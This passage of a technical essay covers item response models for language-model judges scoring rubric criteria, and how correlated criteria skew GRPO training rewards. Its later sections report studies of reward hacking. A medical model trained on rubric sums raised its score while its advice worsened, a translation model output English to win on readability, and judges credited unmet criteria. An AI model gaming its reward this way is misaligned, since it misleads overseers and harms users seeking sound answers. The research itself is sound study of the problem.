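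An experiment by Yazdani and colleagues fits this picture only loosely. They deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared a reward based on fitted quality with the plain share of criteria met. They measured how close each stayed to the advantages computed from the share of criteria met on clean verdicts. When the errors favoured longer responses, fitted quality did worse in all 19 comparisons, by 1.2 percentage points on average. When the errors affected only 30% of the criteria, it did better in all 19, by 5.1 points. An item response model can give less weight to a few unreliable criteria, but it can't correct an error that affects the whole rubric. However, fitted quality also did slightly worse when random errors unrelated to length affected all criteria equally, so the length result may partly have another cause.

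Detecting a shared influence requires information from outside the judge's own verdicts. Sunkavalli could measure halo because twelve judges scored the same essays, so the estimate of each essay's quality didn't depend on any one judge. An error common to all twelve would still have counted as quality. Expert verdicts on a sample of responses are better, provided the experts judge the criteria separately. To test for the influence of length, one can add irrelevant but harmless text to some responses and have the judge grade both versions. If the judge marks more criteria as met in the padded versions, it is rewarding length, regardless of the value of Q3.

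## Testlet models and their relatives

An analyst who suspects that some criteria are dependent, because of their wording or a high Q3, then needs a model that doesn't count each of them as separate evidence. Psychometricians have several such models, which make different assumptions about the cause of the dependence. Some need far more data than others.

### Scoring a testlet as one graded item

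The simplest method is to add up the verdicts in a testlet and treat the total as one item with several score levels. In the medicine rubric, the four readability criteria become a single item with a score from 0 to 4, which leaves three items instead of six. Write $S$ for the testlet's total. The generalized partial credit model is

$$\log\frac{P(S=s\mid z)}{P(S=s-1\mid z)} = a\,(z-b_s)$$

The threshold $b_s$ is the quality at which totals of $s$ and $s-1$ are equally likely, and $a$ is the discrimination of the whole testlet.

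The thresholds capture the dependence within a testlet. For four locally independent criteria, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the thresholds would be −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. If the criteria overlap, totals of 0 and 4 become more common and the totals in between become rarer, which moves the thresholds closer together or reverses their order. The model doesn't specify how the verdicts within a testlet are related, so it can handle any cause of dependence, including prerequisites and competing criteria. It still assumes that different testlets are locally independent.

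The testlet's total can receive a smaller weight only if the model lets discrimination differ between items. The original partial credit model, from *A Rasch model for partial credit scoring*, gives all items the same discrimination. Its estimate of quality then depends only on the number of criteria met, so four copies of a criterion still count four times.

This method needs fewer parameters than scoring the criteria separately. The readability testlet has five (four thresholds and one discrimination), while four separate criteria have eight. The method needn't lose much information either. *CalibratedRubric* notes that a graded item with $L$ well-separated levels can carry up to $L-1$ times the information of a yes-or-no item with the same discrimination. But the method discards the pattern of verdicts. A response that only defines its terms gets the same score as one that only avoids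 jargon, even if one criterion is much more informative. A program also can't estimate the threshold for a total that never occurs, as happens when criteria are near-duplicates.

### A random effect for each testlet

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, kept the separate verdicts and added a hidden variable for each combination of examinee and testlet. For a rubric, the probability that response $i$ meets criterion $j$ in testlet $t$ becomes

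$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(z_i+u_{it}-b_j)}}$$

The testlet effect $u_{it}$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and is independent of quality $z_i$. A response that is very clear for its overall quality has a positive effect on the readability testlet, which raises its chance of meeting all four criteria. Given $z_i$ and $u_{it}$, the verdicts are independent. If $\sigma_t^2$ is 0, the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. If $\sigma_t^2$ equals the variance of quality, clarity matters as much as quality to these criteria.

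The testlet model suits underlying dependence, where a second trait affects a whole group of criteria, and cases where an author has split a broad criterion into parts. It poorly describes two near-duplicates inside a larger testlet, because a single shared effect can't make one pair much more dependent than the others. It also can't represent competing criteria, since a shared effect always moves the verdicts in the same direction.

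Fitting the model requires estimating an effect for each pair of response and testlet from only a few verdicts. Bradlow and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws each unknown from its probability distribution given the current values of the others. They applied the model to SAT data and found in simulations that the overstatement of precision depends on the variance of the testlet effects and on the design of the testlets. *A General Bayesian Model for Testlets* (Wang, Bradlow and Wainer, 2002) extended the model to items with more than two score levels, so it can handle rubrics that allow partial credit.

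Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke (2021), in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*, object that the method adds many parameters and needs enough respondents and enough items in each testlet. They model the covariance between the items without estimating an effect for each person. This seems better suited to rubrics, where testlets are usually small and there is no need to estimate the clarity effect of a particular response.

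### A worked example with continuous scores

The cost of ignoring a testlet is easiest to calculate when the judge gives continuous scores. Suppose three criteria measure quality plus a shared effect, and a fourth measures quality alone:

$$X_j = z + u + e_j \quad (j=1,2,3), \qquad X_4 = z + e_4$$

Quality $z$, the shared effect $u$ and the four noise terms are independent normal variables, each with variance 1. The precision of an estimate of $z$ is the reciprocal of its error variance, so it corresponds to Fisher information.

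The average of the three grouped scores is $z + u$ plus noise of variance 1/3. Its error variance is 4/3, which gives a precision of 0.75. The fourth score has a precision of 1, so the four scores together have a precision of 1.75.

An analyst who assumes local independence treats the four scores as having independent errors, three with variance 2 and one with variance 1. Their precisions are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 2.5. An estimate that uses these precisions as weights is less precise than that total, because the shared effect enters three times. The error variance of the weighted sum is 1.5² + 3 × 0.5² + 1 = 4, so the true precision is 2.5² / 4 = 1.56. The plain sum has a precision of 4² / (3² + 3 + 1) = 1.23, and the fourth criterion alone has a precision of 1.

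The best estimate splits the group's precision of 0.75 equally among its three criteria, so each gets a weight of 0.25, a quarter of the fourth criterion's weight.

The errors grow with the size of the group:

| Criteria in the group | Precision with the best weights | Precision claimed under independence | Precision achieved with those weights | Precision of the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
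| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 6.00 | 1.26 | 1.09 |

With the best weights, adding criteria helps a little but can never raise the total above 2. In the plain sum, every criterion added to the group makes the measurement worse. If the rubric's author wants to reward the shared effect, such as readability, they may prefer to give the group a larger weight, but this adds no evidence about $z$.

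Replacing the three scores with their total loses no information in this example, because the three criteria are interchangeable. The graded-item method would also reach 1.75 if the model weighted the total correctly. Keeping the criteria in a testlet separate can help more when they differ more.

### The bifactor model

The testlet model ties two properties of a criterion together. If one readability criterion depends twice as strongly on quality as another, it must also depend twice as strongly on clarity, because $a_j$ multiplies both. The bifactor model removes this restriction:

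$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha_j z_i + \lambda_j u_{it} + c_j$$

Each criterion now has one slope for quality, $\alpha_j$, and another for its testlet's effect, $\lambda_j$. The intercept $c_j$ replaces the difficulty, and each $u_{it}$ has variance 1. The testlet model is the special case in which $\lambda_j/\alpha_j$ is the same for every criterion in a testlet. In the medicine rubric, "defines technical terms" probably depends less on clarity than "readable by a layperson" does, and only the bifactor model can represent this difference. The bifactor model can also represent criteria that compete, if their slopes on the testlet effect have opposite signs.

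Rijmen (2009), in *Three Multidimensional Models for Testlet-Based Tests*, connected these models to a third, in which quality influences a criterion only through its testlet. Suppose the readability criteria depend on clarity $\theta_{it}$ with slope $\alpha_j'$, and clarity is $\theta_{it} = \gamma_t z_i + \xi_{it}$, where $\xi_{it}$ is the part of clarity unrelated to quality. Substituting gives

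$$\alpha_j'\theta_{it} = \alpha_j'\gamma_t\left(z_i + \frac{\xi_{it}}{\gamma_t}\right)$$

This is the testlet model with $a_j = \alpha_j'\gamma_t$ and $u_{it} = \xi_{it}/\gamma_t$. It is therefore reasonable when good responses tend to be clear and clarity then determines the verdicts, but not when quality also affects some criteria directly.

Rijmen compared the models on 13,508 people's answers to 20 reading comprehension questions about four passages. BIC measures misfit and penalises additional parameters, so lower values are better.

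| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| No testlets | 40 | 323,161 |
| Testlet (second-order form) | 44 | 322,112 |
| Bifactor | 60 | 321,864 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the four testlet effects. The bifactor model still fitted better, and the ratios $\lambda_j/\alpha_j$ varied widely within passages, so the restriction was clearly wrong for these questions. Leaving out the testlets shrank most slopes on quality slightly toward zero, as expected for a test with several small testlets.

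The bifactor model also corrects the misleading result for the medicine rubric in the previous section, where the single latent variable mostly measured readability. If the analyst puts the four readability criteria in a testlet, the correlations of 0.2 between criteria in different testlets imply that all six criteria have a loading of $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ on quality. The remaining 0.4 of the correlation between readability criteria gives each of those four a loading of $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$ on clarity. These loadings reproduce all 15 correlations, including the one between the dose and the interaction.

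The bifactor model is faster to fit because its testlet effects are independent, so a program can average over them one at a time alongside quality. With four testlets and ten grid points per variable, this takes four grids of 100 cells, while averaging over all five variables at once would take a grid of 100,000. *bfactor*, by Chalmers, documents a function in the R package mirt that fits the model this way.

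The usual bifactor model assumes that quality and the testlet effects are uncorrelated. Federiakin and Wilson (2025), in *Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model*, argue that this assumption is often nonsensical. On a mathematics test, it would make general mathematical ability unrelated to the algebra and geometry factors. They prove that a Rasch version can estimate all the correlations if at least one item depends only on the general factor and no item belongs to two testlets. The medicine rubric meets this condition because the dose and interaction criteria belong to no testlet. However, "quality" would then mean whatever those two criteria have in common, which is accuracy. A rubric author who wanted to measure overall quality would do better to keep the uncorrelated version and read the testlet effect as the part of clarity that quality doesn't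 predict.

### Direct interactions between criteria

Near-duplicates don't need a hidden trait to explain them. Models with direct interactions instead let the verdict on one criterion change the odds of the verdict on another. Wilson and Adams (1995), in *Rasch Models for Item Bundles*, developed a flexible family of models for items that share a common attribute. The simplest interaction model for two criteria is

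$$P(G_1,G_2\mid z) \propto \exp\bigl(G_1(z-b_1)+G_2(z-b_2)+\delta\,G_1G_2\bigr)$$

The interaction $\delta$ is the log-odds ratio between the two verdicts at fixed quality. It is positive for overlapping criteria, negative for competing ones and zero under local independence.

In the earlier example of near-duplicates, 34% of equally good responses met both criteria, 34% met neither, and 16% met each one alone. The interaction is then ln(0.34² / 0.16²) = 1.51. If $z = 0$ for these responses, both difficulties are 0.75. The probability of meeting the second criterion is 0.32 for a response that fails the first and 0.68 for one that meets it. Each difficulty now describes how hard the criterion is for responses that fail the other one. It is no longer the quality at which half of responses meet the criterion, because half of these responses meet each criterion even though their quality is 0.75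 below its difficulty.

When one rubric item is a prerequisite for another, the analyst can combine them into a single graded item. For example, if a response can't meet "explains why that maximum matters" without meeting "states the maximum dose", it can meet neither item, only the dose item, or both. Summing the two items gives these outcomes scores of 0, 1 and 2, and no information is lost because each score corresponds to exactly one outcome.

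The number of interactions grows quickly with the size of the testlet. A testlet of four criteria has six pairs and 16 possible patterns of verdicts, while a testlet of ten has 45 pairs and 1,024 patterns. Interaction models are therefore most useful for a few pairs that an author already suspects are dependent.

The table compares the models for the medicine rubric, with criteria 1 to 4 as the testlet and a separate discrimination for every item.

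| Model | Parameters | Dependence it represents best |
|---|---|---|
| No testlet | 12 | None |
| Graded item | 9 | Any within the testlet, at the cost of detail |
| Random testlet effect | 13 | A second trait that affects the criteria in proportion to quality |
| Bifactor | 16 | A second trait that affects some criteria more than others |
| All pairwise interactions | 18 | Near-duplicates and competing pairs |

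Like Q3, none of these models can detect a halo that affects every criterion equally.

### Several judges for one response

Using more than one judge lets researchers separate some halo from quality, but it also adds a source of dependence. Two judges who apply the same criterion to the same response read the same sentences, so their verdicts should agree more often than the response's overall quality would predict.

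The many-facet Rasch model, which Sunkavalli used to measure halo, adjusts for each judge's severity but otherwise treats verdicts as independent once quality is fixed. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that this assumption is a problem because the model's standard error for an examinee's ability shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, even if the examinee answers no more questions.

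Suppose there are five criteria, and the correct score on each is quality plus an independent error of variance 1. Three judges score every criterion, and each adds an independent error of variance 1 to each score. The average of the 15 scores then has an error variance of 1/5 + 1/15 = 0.27. A model that treats the 15 scores as independent would give 2/15 = 0.13. As the number of judges grows, the true error variance approaches 0.20, while the model's estimate approaches zero.

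The *hierarchical rater model* of Patz and colleagues avoids this with two stages. In the first, each response has an unobserved *ideal rating* $\xi$ on each criterion, the score that a perfect rater would give. This rating depends on quality through a partial credit model. In the second stage, rater $r$ gives the score $k$ with probability

$$P(k\mid\xi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\xi-\phi_r)^2}{2\psi_r^2}\right)$$

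A negative $\phi_r$ means the rater is severe, and a large $\psi_r$ means the rater is inconsistent. For yes-or-no verdicts, the second stage needs only two numbers per judge, the rate at which it accepts unmet criteria and the rate at which it rejects met ones. Adding judges makes the ideal ratings more certain, but it cannot reduce the standard error below what it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

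Patz and colleagues simulated 500 examinees, five items and three raters, with a true variance in ability of 4. The facets model estimated the variance as 3.32, with a 95% interval from 2.82 to 3.89, which excludes the true value. The hierarchical model estimated it as 4.25, with an interval from 3.12 to 5.40. They had generated the data from the hierarchical model, so that model was bound to fit well, but the example shows that the facets model's intervals can be much too narrow. Fitting the hierarchical model to 537 real examinees, 11 items and 38 raters took about half an hour on a computer of the time, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

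The *rater bundle model* takes the direct-interaction approach. Wilson and Hoskens (2001), in *The Rater Bundle Model*, note that facets models underestimate measurement error when several raters score the same work. Their model adds an interaction for each pair of raters to measure how much more they agree than the examinee's ability and the raters' severities would predict. This interaction could represent unusually frequent agreement between two judges from the same model family, whereas the basic hierarchical model has no parameter for particular pairs. But twelve judges form 66 pairs, and Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, note that estimation becomes infeasible with many raters or items. *Rater effect comparability in local independence and rater bundle models* (2014) found that a rater bundle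 model identified severity and leniency more accurately than a model that assumed independence, although statistics on raters' inaccuracy barely changed.

AI researchers still use facets models for repeated ratings. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) fitted one to 15 people's ratings of machine-written and human-written summaries. After they adjusted for raters' severity and use of the scale, two language models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking. Correcting for harsh raters is worthwhile, but the raters scored each summary on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, and a rater's score for overall quality surely depends on the other three. The facets model therefore probably counts some of the same evidence twice.

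### Repeated calls and shared errors

The hierarchical rater model solves the problem of shared responses only if the judges' errors are independent given the ideal rating. Repeated calls to one judge clearly violate this assumption. If a judge always mistakes a long answer for a complete one, calling it 20 times will make the estimated ideal rating converge on the judge's usual verdict instead of the correct one.

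Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, had each of seven judges score the same material with four versions of a prompt that differed only in typos, line breaks or synonyms. They treated the four versions as separate items that share one latent quality. On image generation and editing, reliability ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, largely because each model was asked nearly the same question four times. Yet the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human ratings, and the judges may have been evaluating something different from what the humans were.

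A panel of different models only partly solves this. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models each judge's log-odds of preferring one of two answers as a multiple of a latent variable, plus the judge's bias and independent noise. The paper describes the latent variable as the preference the panel shares, and uses correct labels only for evaluation. An error that all the judges make therefore becomes part of the latent variable.

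Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, investigated how often models do share errors. They gave 18 language models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology, then looked for pairs of models that failed the same questions too often. Write $Y_{it} = 1$ if model $i$ gets question $t$ wrong, $p_{it}$ for the probability of that error given the question's difficulty, and $e_t$ for the share of the other 16 models that answer correctly. Their index for models $i$ and $j$ over $T$ questions is

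$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(Y_{it}Y_{jt}-p_{it}p_{jt})$$

The first index has an expected value of zero for independent models and gives the most weight to shared errors on easy questions. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option. Both indices showed significant dependence within and across model families, including among recent models from different companies, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

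They then used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as judges of the models' answers to 1,000 other questions, on law and business. A judge was more likely to accept a model's wrong answers when the two had shared more errors on the first set. The rank correlation was 0.508 for the first index and 0.520 for the second. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

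The evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks from those figures. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the first index's correlation fell to 0.289 on law and business and 0.032 on mathematics. A residual correlation based on the same idea as Q3 was also close to zero on mathematics. With only three judges, many of the judge-model pairs behind each correlation involved the same judge, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

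Correcting for the dependence brought almost no benefit. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and giving dependent judges less weight as well raised it to 88.2%. With only three judges, there may have been little redundancy to remove. The audit measured dependence in the models' own answers, not in their verdicts on rubric criteria, so it can't show how many independent judges a rubric panel is equivalent to. But its results make it unsafe to assume that judges from different companies make independent errors.

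### Fitting a testlet model to a rubric

A model can estimate a testlet effect only from correlations within that testlet. A testlet of two criteria has one correlation, which is enough to estimate the variance $\sigma_t^2$ but not two separate bifactor slopes. A testlet of three has three correlations for three slopes, so none is left over to check the fit. A testlet of four has six correlations for four slopes, which makes it the smallest that can reveal a poor fit on its own.

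The slopes for quality come mainly from correlations between testlets. In general, a rubric needs at least three testlets to estimate them, counting a criterion that stands alone as a testlet of one. The medicine rubric has exactly three, so its estimates are fragile. The estimated loading of a readability criterion, for example, is calculated by dividing by the correlation between the dose and interaction criteria. With 48 responses, that correlation could easily be 0.05 or 0.35 instead of 0.2, which would greatly change the estimated loading.

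The number of responses needed depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the scores on four criteria correlate at 0.5 once quality is fixed, the standard error of that correlation would be about 0.19 with eight responses, 0.07 with 48 and 0.05 with 105, assuming continuous scores and exactly known quality. Yes-or-no verdicts and uncertain quality make these errors larger. A typical group of eight rollouts is far too small for its own testlet model. Forty-eight responses might be enough to estimate one variance, but probably not a full set of bifactor slopes.

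If many prompts have rubrics with similar testlets, an analyst can pool data across those testlets. For example, item difficulties could differ by prompt while all readability testlets share one variance. This assumes that the dependence among a testlet's items is about equally strong across prompts, which is plausible for general writing criteria but less so for groups of medical facts.

All these models take the grouping of criteria into testlets as given, so somebody also has to choose it. The rubric's author is usually best placed to do this, and should do it before seeing the verdicts. A language model could propose groups from the wording, and would probably recognise paraphrases that share no words. Q3 can then identify dependent pairs that the grouping missed. Some criteria will fit in two testlets, but the standard models allow each criterion only one. For example, "Explains the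 interaction in plain language" belongs with both readability and accuracy.

Whether these models improve rubric grading is largely unknown. A limited search of preprints found no testlet or bifactor model fitted to a language model's verdicts on rubric criteria, but could easily have missed one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes recent applications of item response theory to judges, including a graded response model of the kind Choi and colleagues used. *CalibratedRubric* recommends a multidimensional model if its assumption of one dominant trait fails, but leaves fitting one to future work. Existing methods for turning verdicts into rewards also assume independence. The verdicts that Yazdani and colleagues collected, with 48 rollouts per prompt, would suit a first test, especially if an author grouped the criteria beforehand and the analysis pooled similar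 testlets across prompts.

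## How dependent criteria distort the training reward

Developers who don't model the dependence usually train on the sum of the verdicts, weighted by each criterion's points. GRPO responds only to differences between rollouts, so a criterion's influence depends on its points, how much its verdict varies across rollouts, and how that verdict correlates with the others.

### Points and variance shares

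Scale the weights so that they add up to 1 and write the reward as $R = \sum_j w_j G_j$. The variance of $R$ then splits exactly into one part per criterion. The *variance share* of criterion $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_j, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G_j) + \sum_{k\neq j} w_j w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_j,G_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

A hypothetical rubric has six criteria worth equal points, and each verdict is rescaled to have variance 1. Four of the criteria correlate at 0.8 with one another, and the other two are uncorrelated with any other criterion. The sum of the four verdicts has variance 4 + 12 × 0.8 = 13.6, and the other two add 2. The four criteria therefore hold 67% of the points but account for 13.6 / 15.6 = 87% of the variance in the total score. They would account for 76% at a correlation of 0.2 and 89% at a correlation of 1.

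A criterion's effect on the reward also depends on its variance. A pass/fail verdict with pass probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.05 at 95%. Suppose all six verdicts are uncorrelated, 95% of rollouts give the correct dose, and 50% of rollouts meet each of the other five criteria. The dose criterion then accounts for a sixth of the points but less than 4% of the variance in the total score.

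This problem is familiar from league tables and other composite indices. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all standardised to the same variance. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts about three times as much as publications, although the formula weights them equally. In most of the six real indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights could give the indicators their stated importance.

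A variance share can be negative, which is partly why they prefer squared correlations, but a negative share is informative for a training reward. Suppose four criteria ask for more content and correlate at 0.5 with one another, while a fifth asks for brevity and correlates at −0.4 with each of them. With equal points, the covariance between brevity and the sum is 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6. Brief rollouts earn the point for brevity but lose more than that on the other four criteria, so on average they score lower than long ones.

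Variance shares reflect all correlation between verdicts, including the part that comes from quality. In the medicine rubric, the readability criteria correlated at 0.6 and all other pairs at 0.2. Readability then accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 67% if every pair correlated at 0.2, so only nine percentage points come from local dependence.

### The medicine rubric under GRPO

Suppose the policy samples four rollouts for the medicine question. Rollout A meets only the four readability criteria, and rollout B meets only the two on the dose and the interaction. Rollout C meets all six, and rollout D meets none. If every criterion is worth the same number of points, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so A's advantage is (0.667 − 0.5) / 0.373 = 0.45.

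| Rollout | Criteria met | Points reward | Advantage | Reward with readability counted once | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | all | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The points reward makes A more likely and B less likely. Counting the four readability criteria as one reverses both effects, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same.

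Merging the four completely is an extreme choice. If they correlate at 0.5 once quality is fixed, as in the earlier example, they provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent criteria, which suggests making each worth 0.4 points. B still scores higher, but its advantage is only 0.16. The two rollouts tie when each readability criterion is worth half a point.

The four rollouts can't show which criteria are redundant. Criteria 5 and 6 also receive the same verdict on every rollout, so someone who looked only at this group might merge them too, and A and B would then tie. Merging the readability criteria but not these two makes sense because the dose and the interaction are separate facts, and a larger sample of responses should confirm this.

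### What repeated updates do to the policy

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* writes the GRPO update as an average over rollouts of the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. This 2025 paper omits the small floor under the standard deviation only in its idealised analysis. For rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the update without that floor is

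$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

In the example, C has the highest advantage under either way of counting, so a policy that can already write answers like C will learn to write more of them. In that case, the overlap mostly affects how fast the policy learns each skill.

A toy policy with one parameter for clarity and one for accuracy shows the size of this effect. Each rollout meets either all four readability criteria or none, and either both accuracy criteria or neither. At the start, 20% of rollouts are clear and, independently, 20% are accurate. If the policy follows the average GRPO update, only 69% of its rollouts are accurate by the time 90% are clear. If the four readability criteria are counted as one, 69% are clear by the time 90% are accurate. Longer training closes the gap, because once nearly every rollout is clear, the readability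 verdicts stop varying and accuracy determines the advantages.

The outcome is worse when the policy can't do both, for example because of a length limit. If it can write only answers like A or B, a group with two of each gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so the advantages would be the same if A scored 0.51 and B 0.49. Repeated updates therefore push the policy toward writing only clear answers that lack the dose and the interaction. Even a slight overcount of readability can cause this if it puts A ahead of B.

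Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between one part of a summed reward and the advantage in a large group. It is the covariance of that part with the total, divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the example with four correlated criteria, the correlation is 0.86 for each of the four and 0.25 for each of the other two.

They also saw one part of a reward dominate training. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, rewarding accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. Standardising each reward separately before adding them prevented this. Readability rose only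 to 0.69, accuracy rose to 0.66, and a judge preferred the trained model to the original in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% under ordinary GRPO.

That experiment is evidence about unequal variances. Standardising wouldn't help with the six criteria above because their variances are already equal. The four correlated criteria would still account for 87% of the variance in the total score.

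### Compensation between criteria

Training on rubric sums can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to dependence. A sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the medicine rubric, a response with the wrong maximum dose could still score 0.83 even if all six verdicts were independent.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) investigates this kind of compensation in medical answers. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on automatically generated rubrics, using three random seeds, and measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness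 from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. To "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The study also measured how edits to 300 of the untrained model's answers changed the reward. Naming a specific item from the checklist without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore raise its score by dropping the most important advice and mentioning one more medical term.

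The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. If $q_i$ is 1 when a response complies with criterion $i$, and group $I_k$ has weight $\tilde w_k$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

With ProRubric, a response earns credit for a criterion only if it also meets the others in its group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". A response that the clause applies to gets no credit for the group. To separate the effect of grouping from that of the new wording, the study tested a version that grouped the original criteria without rewording them.

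| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the method of combining verdicts matters. But every trained model in the table still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. The effect also varied by subject. On a separate set of general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

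The study didn't measure correlations between verdicts. Its closest test of redundancy was the run with adjusted weights, which gave zero weight to formatting criteria and to the 11.3% of criteria tagged as duplicates, tripled the weight of critical criteria and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness didn't recover at all, which suggests that duplicated criteria weren't the main cause of the collapse. However, the run changed several weights at once, and criteria can overlap without being tagged as duplicates.

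Grouping criteria also doesn't correct double counting. In ProRubric, a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If the medicine rubric had one group for readability and one for accuracy, their weights would be 4 and 2, so rollout A would still score 0.67 and rollout B would score 0.33.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two other causes of distorted reward: the judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) providing the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same rubrics.

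Judge error was measured as the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the rubrics, in which about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material.

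Their explanation and the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are compatible. In the latter study, adding one criterion requiring the response to stay on topic and suit the user raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the existing criteria did. The gain isn't surprising, because the new criterion closely resembled the physicians' own, but it shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the aggregation method.

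Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure dependence either. It may still have been present, since each judge graded the whole rubric in one call, which can increase halo. In 21% of the errors they classified, the judge had checked only whether the response was on the right topic. A judge that does this might accept several criteria on that topic together. But the study counted errors one criterion at a time, so we can't tell from the published rates how often this happened. The fall in conciseness also resembles the example of a brevity criterion with a negative share, but a rubric that barely mentions brevity would produce the same result.

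### Unequal reward gains

Some judges return a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, usually computed from the probabilities they assign to "Yes" and "No". In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's *reward gain* $\Delta_k$ as the difference between the judge's average score on responses that truly meet the criterion and its average score on those that don't. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the reward by $w_k\Delta_k$ on average, not by $w_k$. If the judge is confident about jargon but less confident about drug interactions, jargon gets more influence than its points suggest. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains varied widely, with a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3.

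Fan and colleagues tried to correct the distortion by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but this made the rankings worse, even with the correct verdicts available. On a public dataset with labelled criteria, the share of response groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. A small gain often means that the judge barely distinguishes responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise in its score.

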